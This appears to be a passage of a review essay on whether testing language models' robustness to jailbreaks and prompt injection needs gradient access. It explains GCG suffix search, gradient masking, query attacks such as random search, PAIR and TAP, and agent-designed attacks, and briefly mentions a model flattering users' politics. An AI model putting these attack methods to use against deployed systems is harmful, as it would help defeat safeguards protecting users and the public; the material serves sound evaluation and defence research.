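# Whether adversarial robustness evaluation of language models needs gradient access

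## What a robustness test measures and what kinds of access a tester can have

Adversarial robustness evaluation means attacking a system to estimate how well it will withstand real attackers. Developers of large language models rely on it when they claim that a model refuses dangerous requests or ignores malicious text in a web page. The evidence for such a claim is that testers' attacks failed, which means little if the attacks were weak. Researchers disagree about what a good attack requires. Some think the tester must be able to compute gradients through the model, which requires access to its inner workings. Others think it is enough to send inputs and read the replies, and a third group thinks knowing how the defence works matters more than gradients do.

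### Language models, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them) and returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again. The pick is usually random, so the model can refuse a question on one run and answer it on the next.

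A tester can also use the probabilities to measure how close the model is to producing a particular text. This measure, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the text's probability, so a likelier text has a lower loss. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the input changes. Computing it requires working backwards through the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

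Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a user what the model was trained to refuse. For example, a quiz assistant for children might be trained never to give away an answer. It refuses when a child asks for one, but reveals it when the child claims to be the quiz's author checking the answer sheet. In a prompt injection, the hostile text is inside material that the model reads while it works for someone else. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains a line telling any AI that reads it to answer in limericks, and the assistant replies with a limerick.

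Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Jailbreaks mostly yield content that is harmful to the public, whereas injections can leak a user's files or send emails in the user's name. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the typical injection as involving three parties: a user, an agent acting for the user, and an outside source that the agent consults but that has no legitimate authority to direct it. Many applications are vulnerable to injection because, as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains, they put the developer's instructions and third-party data into one stream of natural language, with no reliable way to keep the two apart.

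### What an attack success rate counts

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its goal. This rate means little without knowing how many tries the attacker had at each case and who or what judged success.

The number of tries per request can affect a measured success rate more than anything else. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own jailbreak method on the model Llama 2 13B-chat, against 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard gradient-guided search. Huang and colleagues' method drew 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success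 in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and her co-authors also sent 160 unaltered requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes the output very random, and counted a request as a success if any reply passed their automated judge. The success rate was 83%. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly concluded from its own experiments on hijacking AI agents that testing over multiple attempts may give more realistic results.

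Judges make mistakes too, and the mistakes do not cancel out. The expected reported success rate equals the true success rate times the judge's hit rate, plus the true failure rate times the judge's false-alarm rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems against which half of all attacks succeed, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge's errors are more often false successes on one system and false failures on the other, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is safer.

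### Worst-case robustness, and why a failed attack proves little

Ordinary software testing estimates average behaviour by sampling typical inputs and counting the failures. An attacker looks for inputs that cause failures, so security depends on worst-case robustness, which is how the system behaves on the most damaging input an attacker can submit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide written mainly for image classifiers, shows how much the two can differ. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. The system will almost certainly look flawless, though someone who searches for the failure deliberately may still find it.

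Suppose an attacker may submit any input *x* from some set *A*, and let *s*(*x*) be the probability that *x* succeeds. The attacker's best result is the maximum of *s*(*x*) over *A*, and worst-case robustness is one minus that maximum. Nobody can compute the maximum for a language model, because there are too many possible inputs, so testers use attacks to approach it from below. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time, the maximum is at least 40%, so robustness is at most 60%. If an attack never succeeds, robustness may still be low, because the search may have missed a better input. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robustness. (A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is rarely feasible for large networks.) *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) derives a formal version of this result for models that return a discrete verdict.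 Under stated assumptions, one minus the attack success rate converges to an upper limit on robustness as trials accumulate, and the success rate measures vulnerability only to the family of attacks that the tester used.

More trials do not fix this, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a tester runs an attack on 50 cases and it fails on all of them. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) treats the same problem in medicine, where a small trial has produced no side effects. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − π)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for π gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 5.8% for *n* = 50. So the tester can say with 95% confidence that this attack succeeds on fewer than about 6% of cases like these. Getting the limit below 1% would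 take 299 failures in a row.

The claim covers only cases like the 50, whereas real attackers choose their own. More importantly, it covers only the attack that was tested. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which try to keep a model's attention on the user's task. The fixed attacks supplied with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The team then tuned an automated search to the defences and checked its successes by hand. This search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. No statistical analysis of the 1% could have predicted the 95%, because the two figures measure different attacks. The team concludes that empirical testing can at best fail to prove that a defence is broken.

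### Three levels of access

How good an attack a tester can build depends partly on what the model gives back.

With **text-only access**, the tester sends an input and sees only the final output, as any customer does. If the tester rewords a request to the quiz assistant and gets similar refusals before and after, they cannot tell whether the rewording helped. The tester can still judge each reply, repeat an input to estimate how often it succeeds, and use the wording of refusals as a hint.

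With **score access**, the tester also receives the probabilities of output tokens, or the confidence of a detector that screens inputs. These scores can show a difference between two refusals. For example, a rewording may have raised the probability that the reply would open by giving the answer from 0.1% to 0.4%. The tester keeps that rewording and tries another, measuring progress at each step, but each measurement requires a run of the model.

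**White-box access** covers the weights, the internal states and the gradients. Gradients help a tester search for an adversarial suffix, a short string of tokens appended to a request. If a suffix has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are two million ways to swap a single token. Measuring them all under score access takes two million runs. A single backward pass estimates the effects of all two million swaps, and according to Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, it takes roughly as much computation as two forward runs. The search still has to run its best candidates forward to check them, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and swapping a whole token is a larger one. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that white-box testers can read the internal states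 and fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities, and that testers without white-box access cannot study an input or output filter apart from the system around it.

Authors use different terms for these kinds of access. Nasr and colleagues call both text-only and score access "black-box", while Casper and colleagues call access to output probabilities "grey-box".

A white-box tester can also do everything that the other two can, which is why Carlini and colleagues say that robustness under white-box attack implies robustness under black-box attack, but not the reverse. This implication holds only if the white-box tester uses all the available kinds of attack. Some defences make the gradient uninformative without removing the weakness, which is known as gradient masking, and a tester who runs only gradient attacks will then report robustness that a plain query attack would have disproved.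 But according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the results of black-box tests are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The results of an attack on bare weights have no such guarantee if the product that customers use adds filters to the model.

### Knowledge, effort and adaptation

Three other things tend to travel with access, and arguments about gradients go astray when they are lumped together with it.

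A tester may know exactly how a safeguard works and still have only a text box to type into. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists an attacker's knowledge and capabilities separately, and Casper and colleagues class documentation, code and design details as "outside-the-box" access. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, include complete knowledge of the target model in their definition of white-box access. Yet in their own results, knowledge of a defence helped an attack that used no gradients. The defence, MELON, guards against prompt injection by running the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the model still calls the same tools. With Llama-3.3-70B as the model, a gradient-free search with no explicit knowledge of this mechanism succeeded 76% of the time. When the team gave the search full knowledge of MELON's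 paper and implementation, success rose to 95%. This result covers only one defence on one model.

A robustness test can also measure the effort an attack takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine one model that complies with a harmful request at once and another that gives way on the tenth attempt. If ten attempts are allowed, the attack success rate is 100% for both. They propose counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses, much as security engineers rate a lock or a cipher by its "work factor". They tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten steps per request and another language model as judge. A gradient-guided search used about 400 trillion operations per request on average before it had broken half of them, while a set of prewritten templates used about 23 trillion. Effort can also be measured in people's time. NIST describes a public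 competition in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Researchers disagree about how much effort should count. Ehghaghi's team holds that a defence can protect a model by making attacks take more effort, as well as by making them fail. Nasr's team assumes an attacker with ample computing power, and does not regard a defence as fully secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

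The last item is whether the attack is adaptive, meaning that someone designed or tuned it against the defence under test. Its opposite is a static test set, a fixed list of known attack prompts that testers reuse. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluation against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". They count even the strongest published methods as non-adaptive when run at their default settings, because their inventors tuned them to older defences. Adaptation usually draws on knowledge of the defence and takes effort, but it is separate from both, since a tester can know the design without using it, or use a great deal of computing time on an attack that does not fit the defence.

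The four properties combine freely, as some typical tests show.

| Test | Access | Knowledge of the defence | Effort | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak prompts, each sent once | Text-only | None | Low | No |
| Gradient search at default settings | White-box | Available, unused | High (computing) | No |
| Search tuned to lower a detector's confidence | Score | Partial | High (computing) | Yes |
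| Experts who have read the design and probe it for weeks | Text-only | Full | High (people) | Yes |

An experiment is evidence about the value of gradient access only to the extent that it holds knowledge, effort and adaptation constant, and few experiments do. If a test of the third or fourth kind breaks a system that survived the gradient search, the result does not show that gradients are useless, because the two tests differ in more than gradient access. For the same reason, a tuned, well-funded white-box attack that beats a list of old prompts does not show that gradients are needed.

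### Four families of attack and two questions

A gradient-guided attack computes gradients through the target model and uses them to choose changes to the input. A transfer attack is developed on a surrogate, an open model whose weights the attacker can inspect, and then used unchanged on a target that the attacker cannot inspect. A query-based attack sends inputs to the target, scores the responses and revises the inputs, often using a second language model to rewrite them, as in Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In human red-teaming, people try by hand to make the system fail. Transfer attacks make the access levels harder to separate, because they let someone with text-only access to the target use gradients from the surrogate. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, accordingly counts the use of surrogates among the abilities of a black-box attacker.

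The question of whether robustness testing needs gradient access can mean two things. The first is whether testers need gradients to find a model's weaknesses. In principle they don't, since a person could have typed any string of text that a gradient search finds. The practical question is whether testers without gradients find the same weaknesses, or equally serious ones, with the time and money they have. The second is whether the claims developers make without gradient access are too favourable, which depends on what testers do in practice as well as on what they could do. Even if skilled testers could find the weaknesses using queries alone, most published figures might still overstate robustness because the testers only sent a fixed list of prompts.

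## The case for gradient access

Researchers who want testers to have gradient access argue that a failed attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed. To get a bound close to the true value, a tester should use the strongest attack available, which for a neural network is usually one that follows the gradient. These researchers also cite the history of image classifiers. For several years, designers announced defences that had survived weaker tests, and other researchers then broke many of them with gradient attacks.

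### Gradient attacks on image classifiers

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a probability for each possible label, such as "cat" or "lorry". An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make the classifier choose the wrong label. The usual way to find one is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss on the correct label with respect to every pixel value, then moves each value a small step in whichever direction raises the loss. If a value has moved further from the original than the rules of the test allow, the attacker pulls it back to the limit. One step looks like this:

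*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ᵢ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)))

Here *x*ᵢ is the image after *i* steps, *y* is the correct label, α is the step size, and Proj pulls values back within the limit. A common limit is 8 units on a brightness scale of 256.

A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 numbers to adjust. One backward pass gives the slope for all of them. A tester who sees only the classifier's scores could work out the same slopes by nudging each number in turn, but that takes more than 3,000 runs for a single step. Other methods estimate the gradient with fewer queries, but they still need many. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on images generally converge within 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks quite often need more than 100,000 queries.

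*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial images in 2017. A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences just accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers all claimed robustness to white-box attack. Seven of the defences only seemed robust because their gradients were uninformative. The three researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh in part, while keeping to the designers' limits on pixel changes. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the defences, 5% and 9% for two others, and 55% for the one that partly survived.

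Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). By then nearly all designers were testing against adaptive attacks, which almost none had done in 2017, but many had reused an attack that beat an older defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' own and stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that designers already had the tools for a proper test but had not used them well.

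This history shows that gradient attacks can break defences that have passed other tests. But both teams also studied how each defence worked and designed an attack for it, so the gradients may not have mattered most. People who think knowledge of the defence matters more can cite the same history.

Developers also used gradients to build the defence that resisted attacks best. In adversarial training, the developer runs a gradient attack during training and teaches the model to classify the resulting images correctly. A classifier trained this way kept 47% accuracy under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, who found no sign that its gradients were obscured. Tramèr and colleagues warn that a model trained against a weak attack will not resist stronger ones. Adversarial training also scales poorly to larger models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, according to *Laundering AI Authority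 with Adversarial Examples*.

### Defences that only hid their gradients

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest ten before the image reaches the classifier. Changing a pixel from 42 to 42.1 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack stalls on its first step. Changing the pixel from 42 to 46 still changes the classifier's input, so the weakness remains. Athalye and colleagues found three ways defences masked their gradients like this, and a way around each.

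*Shattered gradients* come from operations like rounding, which have no useful slope. Many defences that use these operations first clean up the image, changing it very little, so the attacker can run the defence normally in the forward direction and treat the clean-up step as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but accurate enough over many steps to find an adversarial example.

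*Stochastic gradients* arise when the defence changes the image at random, for example by resizing it by a different amount each time. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws and so finds an image that fools the classifier on most of them.

*Vanishing and exploding gradients* occur when a defence processes the image through a long loop of repeated computations. Computing the gradient backwards through the loop multiplies many slopes together, and the product shrinks towards zero or grows out of control. The attacker avoids this by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, which lets them compute the gradient without the loop.

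All three remedies require the attacker to have access to the defence's internals. A tester who ran projected gradient descent at its default settings would have reported that these classifiers were robust, so gradient access did not protect the designers from error. Proponents of gradient access reply that it let later researchers find out what had gone wrong.

### When a black-box attack does better

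Carlini and colleagues argue that white-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, since a white-box tester can also run every black-box attack. If a gradient-free attack succeeds more often, the most likely explanation is that the defence is masking its gradients and that a better gradient attack would succeed more often still. The rule applies to individual inputs as well as to averages. Even if two attacks each succeed on 60% of images, the gradient-free attack may break many that the gradient attack cannot. The tester should then examine those images to find out why the gradient attack missed them.

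Other results can give the same warning. Athalye and colleagues list several:

- An attack that takes one large step beats an attack that takes many small ones.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails sometimes, although it could turn the image into a picture of something else.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- Trying 100,000 or more random changes turns up adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.

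Query attacks are still useful to testers who have gradient access. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to run at least one gradient-free attack and a transfer attack on every defence, mainly to check the gradient attack. Transfer attacks work well for this because the attacker computes the gradient on a different model, where the defence cannot interfere with it. A developer who has only black-box results has no gradient attack to compare them with.

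Tramèr and colleagues found that when a loss is hard to differentiate, attacks that use only the classifier's scores or its chosen label can optimise it better than a gradient attack. One of the thirteen defences they broke, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image cause large jumps in the output. This was meant to deprive attackers of a usable gradient. White-box access still helps in such cases, because the tester can see which kind of attack to use.

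The rule is harder to apply to language models. When a query attack outperforms a gradient attack on an image classifier, a tester can reasonably suspect gradient masking, because gradient attacks on images normally work very well. Gradient attacks on text are much less reliable, since a tester cannot change a word by a small amount. A query attack on a language model may therefore do better only because the gradient attack was weak.

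### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

Before 2023, researchers had struggled to make automatic searches work reliably against language models trained to refuse harmful requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which did work on the open models it was tried on. GCG looks for an adversarial suffix by changing one token at a time. In the earlier example of the quiz assistant that must not reveal answers, a tester would look for a suffix that makes it reveal one.

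**Choosing a target reply.** The tester writes an opening that the assistant would produce only if it were complying, such as "The answer to question four is". The loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply with exactly those tokens:

*L* = −log *p*(target | request + suffix)

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a three-token opening with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability is 0.01 and the loss is about 4.6. The search tries to lower the loss on a wanted reply, whereas the attack on image classifiers raised the loss on the correct label. Zou and colleagues target only the opening because a model that has started to comply usually continues, and because many different full replies would count as a success. Their target also repeats the request, since a suffix could otherwise get a bare "Sure" by changing the subject.

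Tokens come from a fixed list, so a token can't be changed slightly. GCG therefore represents each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The model first multiplies this vector by a matrix, and this multiplication also works for fractional entries, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry. Replacing token *a* with token *b* lowers entry *a* from 1 to 0 and raises entry *b* from 0 to 1. If *g* is the gradient at that position, the loss should change by about *g_b* − *g_a*, though this is only a linear estimate from a single point.

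*g_a* is the same for every possible swap at a given position, so the tokens with the lowest *g_b* are the most promising replacements. GCG shortlists the best 256 at each position.

GCG picks 512 swaps at random from the shortlists and runs the model forward on each to get its true loss. This corrects for errors in the gradient-based estimate.

GCG makes the swap with the lowest measured loss, then repeats the process from the new suffix. It is "greedy" because it picks the best swap at each step without accounting for later steps.

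Llama 2, one of the models in the experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single swaps. GCG uses the gradient to narrow these to 256 per position, or 5,120 in total, and measures 512 of them at each step. Over 500 steps, this takes 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes. Measuring every swap at every step would take 320 million forward passes.

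GCG saves computation in two ways, and only one of them needs the gradient. First, it measures 512 swaps instead of 640,000, which a tester with score access could also do by drawing 512 at random from the whole vocabulary. Second, it uses the gradient to choose better swaps than random drawing would. Experiments that remove the gradient and leave the rest of the search unchanged can measure how much better those swaps are.

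### What the 2023 experiments found

Zou and colleagues ran GCG against two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B-chat, and compared it with three earlier methods. In one test, they ran a separate search for each of 100 harmful texts, trying to make the model output the text word for word. In another, they optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. They counted a reply as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, which sometimes required human judgement.

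| Search method | Exact text, Vicuna | Exact text, Llama 2 | New requests, Vicuna | New requests, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

All four methods use gradients, so the table cannot show that gradients beat queries. It does show how much a white-box result depends on the details of the search. GBDA and PEZ use gradients much more heavily than the other two, adjusting continuous stand-ins for the tokens and only later converting these to real tokens, but they had almost no success. AutoPrompt is nearly the same as GCG, except that it picks one position in advance at each step and considers swaps only there. That difference alone accounts for the gap between AutoPrompt's 35% and GCG's 84% on Llama 2. A tester who had only PEZ in 2023 would have found Llama 2 almost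 perfectly robust, despite having full access to the model.

Another result suggests that GCG fell well short of the best possible attack. When the team optimised a separate suffix for each request on Llama 2, 56% of requests succeeded. A single suffix that they optimised on 25 requests together succeeded on 84% of new requests. The two sets of requests were not identical, but the separate searches evidently missed good suffixes, since each could have chosen the general-purpose one.

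These figures are from 2023 and cover models with 7 billion parameters, so they don't indicate how current models would fare. Most attention at the time went to the finding that some suffixes built on open models also worked on closed ones. A different result matters more to the case for gradient access: a modest change to the search showed that models that had looked robust to automatic attack were plainly not.

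### The argument about audits

Casper and colleagues apply this reasoning to external audits, in which someone other than the developer examines a system. When they wrote in 2024, outside auditors of leading models had mostly worked with black-box access. They argue that this is not enough, even for a system that customers will only reach through queries. Four of their claims concern attacks.

One argument for gradient access is that gradient-based optimisation finds stronger attacks. The evidence is best for image classifiers, where white-box methods dominate, and some also comes from work on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Gradient methods are harder to use on language models because text is discrete.

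Supporters of gradient access also argue that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. A transfer attack uses a surrogate model's gradients in place of the target's, and some query attacks use thousands of queries to estimate a gradient that a single backward pass would compute exactly. An auditor with access to the model can compute the target's gradients directly. The argument is persuasive for those two kinds of attack, but it does not cover attacks in which a person or a language model rewrites a request in plain words, because that process does not approximate a gradient.

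Another argument for gradient access is that it finds different failures than query access does. Query attacks on language models tend to produce readable text, while gradient searches tend to produce strings that look like gibberish. A person or model writing in ordinary language would be very unlikely to produce such a string, so an audit that used only queries would probably miss these failures. How much this matters depends on whether real attackers use such strings, and on whether a model that fails on gibberish would also fail on plain language.

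Auditors with full access can attack the model's internal states by altering the numbers that pass between its layers instead of the text it reads. These numbers vary continuously, so the attacker can use gradients much as in attacks on image models. If a model withstands such changes within some range, that is stronger evidence of safety than resistance to text attacks. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may be no text that would produce the altered state.

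Casper and colleagues also concede that some black-box attacks are competitive, particularly against language models, and that some of the most effective ones involve people writing prompts. So for text, their argument about attacks depends less on gradient attacks being stronger than on the two kinds being different and auditors doing best with both.

The rest of the argument concerns interpretation rather than attacks. The team gives the example of a model that may flatter users by adjusting its answers to their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples and look for a pattern, but one with access to the model's internal states can test whether they carry any information about the user's politics. If they do not, the model has nothing to base the flattery on, which is better evidence than any number of examples without flattery. The team admits that such methods are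 still imperfect.

A small amount of fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that the developer had trained the model to withhold. Fine-tuning requires gradients with respect to the weights, not the input, and the auditor does not need to see them. The developer can run the training on its own servers, as OpenAI did when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5. A reader could accept interpretation and fine-tuning as good reasons to give auditors more access and still doubt that a jailbreak test needs gradients.

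Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a key. This is their answer to the objection that a test using gradients measures the wrong threat for a closed model, because real attackers have no gradients. They add that anything a defence keeps secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and impossible to work out from queries. Unlike cryptographic keys, the weights of a large language model are hard to replace, since a developer whose weights leaked would have to train a new model. On this view, a developer whose defence works only while the weights stay private should state that condition as part of any robustness claim.

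### Agents that redesign the attack

The most recent evidence for this position is *Claudini*, first published in March 2026 and since revised. The team gave AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the code and results of more than 30 published attack methods, most of them descended from GCG. An agent would propose a new algorithm to search for adversarial suffixes, write it, test it on a fixed amount of computing, look at the results and try again, for a hundred or more rounds. The agents did not write the suffixes themselves.

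The first experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that judges whether a message breaks a safety policy. An attack succeeded if its suffix made the model classify a harmful request as safe. The agents developed their algorithms on a single request, and the team then tested the algorithms on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with the same computing budget for every method. The best agent-designed method succeeded on 32 of the 40 requests (80%), compared with 19 (47.5%) for the best published method.

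Both figures are probably a little high, because the team picked each winner from many candidates by its score on those same 40 requests. The reported success rate for the best method in a separate run is also inconsistent, at 75% in the main results and 40% in an appendix. This discrepancy does not directly affect the 80% figure, which comes from the other run, but it leaves unclear how reliably the agents can repeat that result.

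The second experiment tested more rigorously whether the improvements were general. The agents developed algorithms to make three unrelated open models output random sequences of tokens. Because these targets are meaningless, an algorithm cannot succeed by exploiting quirks in how models respond to harmful requests. The team then tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection. In each of 50 held-out tasks, the injected text had to make the model print a particular word instead of doing what the user asked. The best agent-designed algorithms succeeded on all 50, while the best published method succeeded on 82%, even after the team had tuned its settings with an automatic program.

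Only the algorithms carried over between models. Each attack on Meta-SecAlign still computed gradients through Meta-SecAlign itself, so this was a white-box test, not a transfer attack. The team ran the 70-billion-parameter model in compressed form and searched over token IDs directly. Some of the sequences they found may not produce the same tokens when typed as text, in which case an ordinary user could not submit them.

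The agents had few new ideas. They made most of their progress by combining parts of published methods and adjusting the settings, and they did far worse when the team withheld the library of earlier work. If recombining known parts raises success from 47.5% to 80%, the published gradient attacks were far from the best possible, and developers who tested with them overestimated their models' robustness. *Claudini* proposes that no one should believe claims about a new defence until it has survived automated attacks of this kind. The test, as the team built it, needs gradients, so adopting the proposal would mean giving them to testers.

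It would also mean revising the 2020 conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. The agents have now automated part of that work. But neither of their targets was designed to hide its gradients, so the experiments don't show whether an agent could diagnose a defence like those of 2018.

*Claudini* does not compare gradients with queries on equal terms. Its baselines include four gradient-free methods, which did much worse than GCG on the random-token task. Their average loss ranged from 10.5 to 15.7, against 4.4 for GCG and about 1.9 for the best agent-designed algorithms, where lower is better. But the team had removed the jailbreak-specific parts of the methods. One of the four, for example, lost its prompt template, its specially chosen starting points and the language model that judged its progress. The task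 also gave no advantage to attacks that work through the meaning of words, and *Claudini* cautions that a method that scores poorly on it is not necessarily weak. A fair comparison would give the same agents the same number of rounds and the same computing budget to improve a query-only attack, and the team did not run one.

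## The case that querying the model is enough

People who attack a closed model cannot compute its gradients, because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and attackers can only send text and read the replies. Researchers who think querying is enough argue that testers need no more access than this, because a robustness test is meant to predict what real attackers will achieve. Testers who only use queries can still accept Kerckhoffs' principle, which Carlini and colleagues would raise in reply and which holds that a defence should work even when the attacker knows how it works. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) follow the principle by assuming that the attacker knows an agent's prompts, tools and message formats in full, and they treat access to the weights as a separate question. The argument does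 not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, or closed models whose weights leak.

Text is also discrete, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. If the shortlist is poor, a search without the gradient loses little. Hofer and colleagues found that TAP, which uses only queries, beat GCG against agents. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) report that their gradient-free search, RAILS, matched gradient-based methods.

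Finally, language models respond to what a text means. Fooling an image classifier takes pixel values that nobody would think of choosing, but a child can fool the quiz assistant just by claiming to be the quiz's author. People and other language models are good at writing such lies. Hofer and colleagues found that a generic message claiming authority often worked against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, within the first two candidates.

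### Random search guided by token probabilities

The simplest automatic method changes the prompt at random and keeps the changes that help. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, begin with a hand-written template that surrounds the request with rules about how to answer, and add a 25-token suffix. At each step, their program alters a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix, sends the new prompt, and reads the log-probability of the token that would open a compliant reply. The program keeps the change if the log-probability has gone up and otherwise returns to the previous suffix.

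The target therefore has to return the probability of one token. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, but the team could usually word the prompt so that the wanted token was among them. Each request was allowed up to ten runs of up to 10,000 steps, or 100,000 queries in total, though one run was usually enough. To save queries, the team often started a hard request from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one, which they call self-transfer.

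They tested 50 harmful requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the reply full marks.

| Target | Template alone | With random search | With self-transfer as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B-chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with a rewritten template | 72% | – | 100% |

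On the Llama models, random search accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. On GPT-4o, the standard template never succeeded, and adding random search hardly helped until the template was rewritten for that model. These results are evidence that querying the model can be enough, but also that the attack may need to be adapted to the target by hand.

Random search struggles when very few strings work. The same team won a 2024 competition to find hidden trigger phrases that the organisers had planted in five versions of Llama 2. Random search over the full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens was very inefficient, so the team compared the five models' weights to see which tokens' internal representations differed most between versions. That cut the candidates to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth, which was few enough for random search. The team needed the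 weights for this, but using gradients improved their entry only slightly, and only on some of the models.

### One model attacking another

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the text that the target returns. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge model grades the reply. The attacker then uses the reply and the grade to write a better prompt. If the quiz assistant answers "I can only share answers with teachers", the attacker can pretend to be a teacher in its next prompt. Random search can't use the meaning of a refusal in this way. The title of Chao and colleagues' paper gives the number of queries as twenty. PAIR's success rate varies widely with the target. In figures that Andriushchenko and colleagues collected from earlier work, it was 60% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10% on Llama 2 7B-chat.

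PAIR can waste its queries by polishing a bad idea. TAP reduces the risk by following several ideas at once, arranged as a tree. Hofer and colleagues adapted it to prompt injection as follows:

- **Branching.** The search starts from three separate ideas. In each round the attacker model writes three new versions of every idea still in play.
- **Scoring.** The program plants each version in an email or document that the target agent will read. The judge grades the agent's response from 1 to 10, with credit for partial progress, and the attacker sees the grade, the response and any tools the agent tried to use.
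- **Pruning.** The program keeps the eight best versions and drops the rest.

The original TAP also discards off-topic prompts before sending them, but Hofer's team found that this step didn't help with injections and left it out. They allowed up to five rounds. The first produces nine versions and each later round up to 24, so a full search tries about 105. Repeating each trial to average out chance takes more queries, but still far fewer than random search.

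### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

PAIR and TAP use an attacker model as they find it. A tester can also train one, by rewarding it whenever its prompts work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, use a standard method, the policy gradient:

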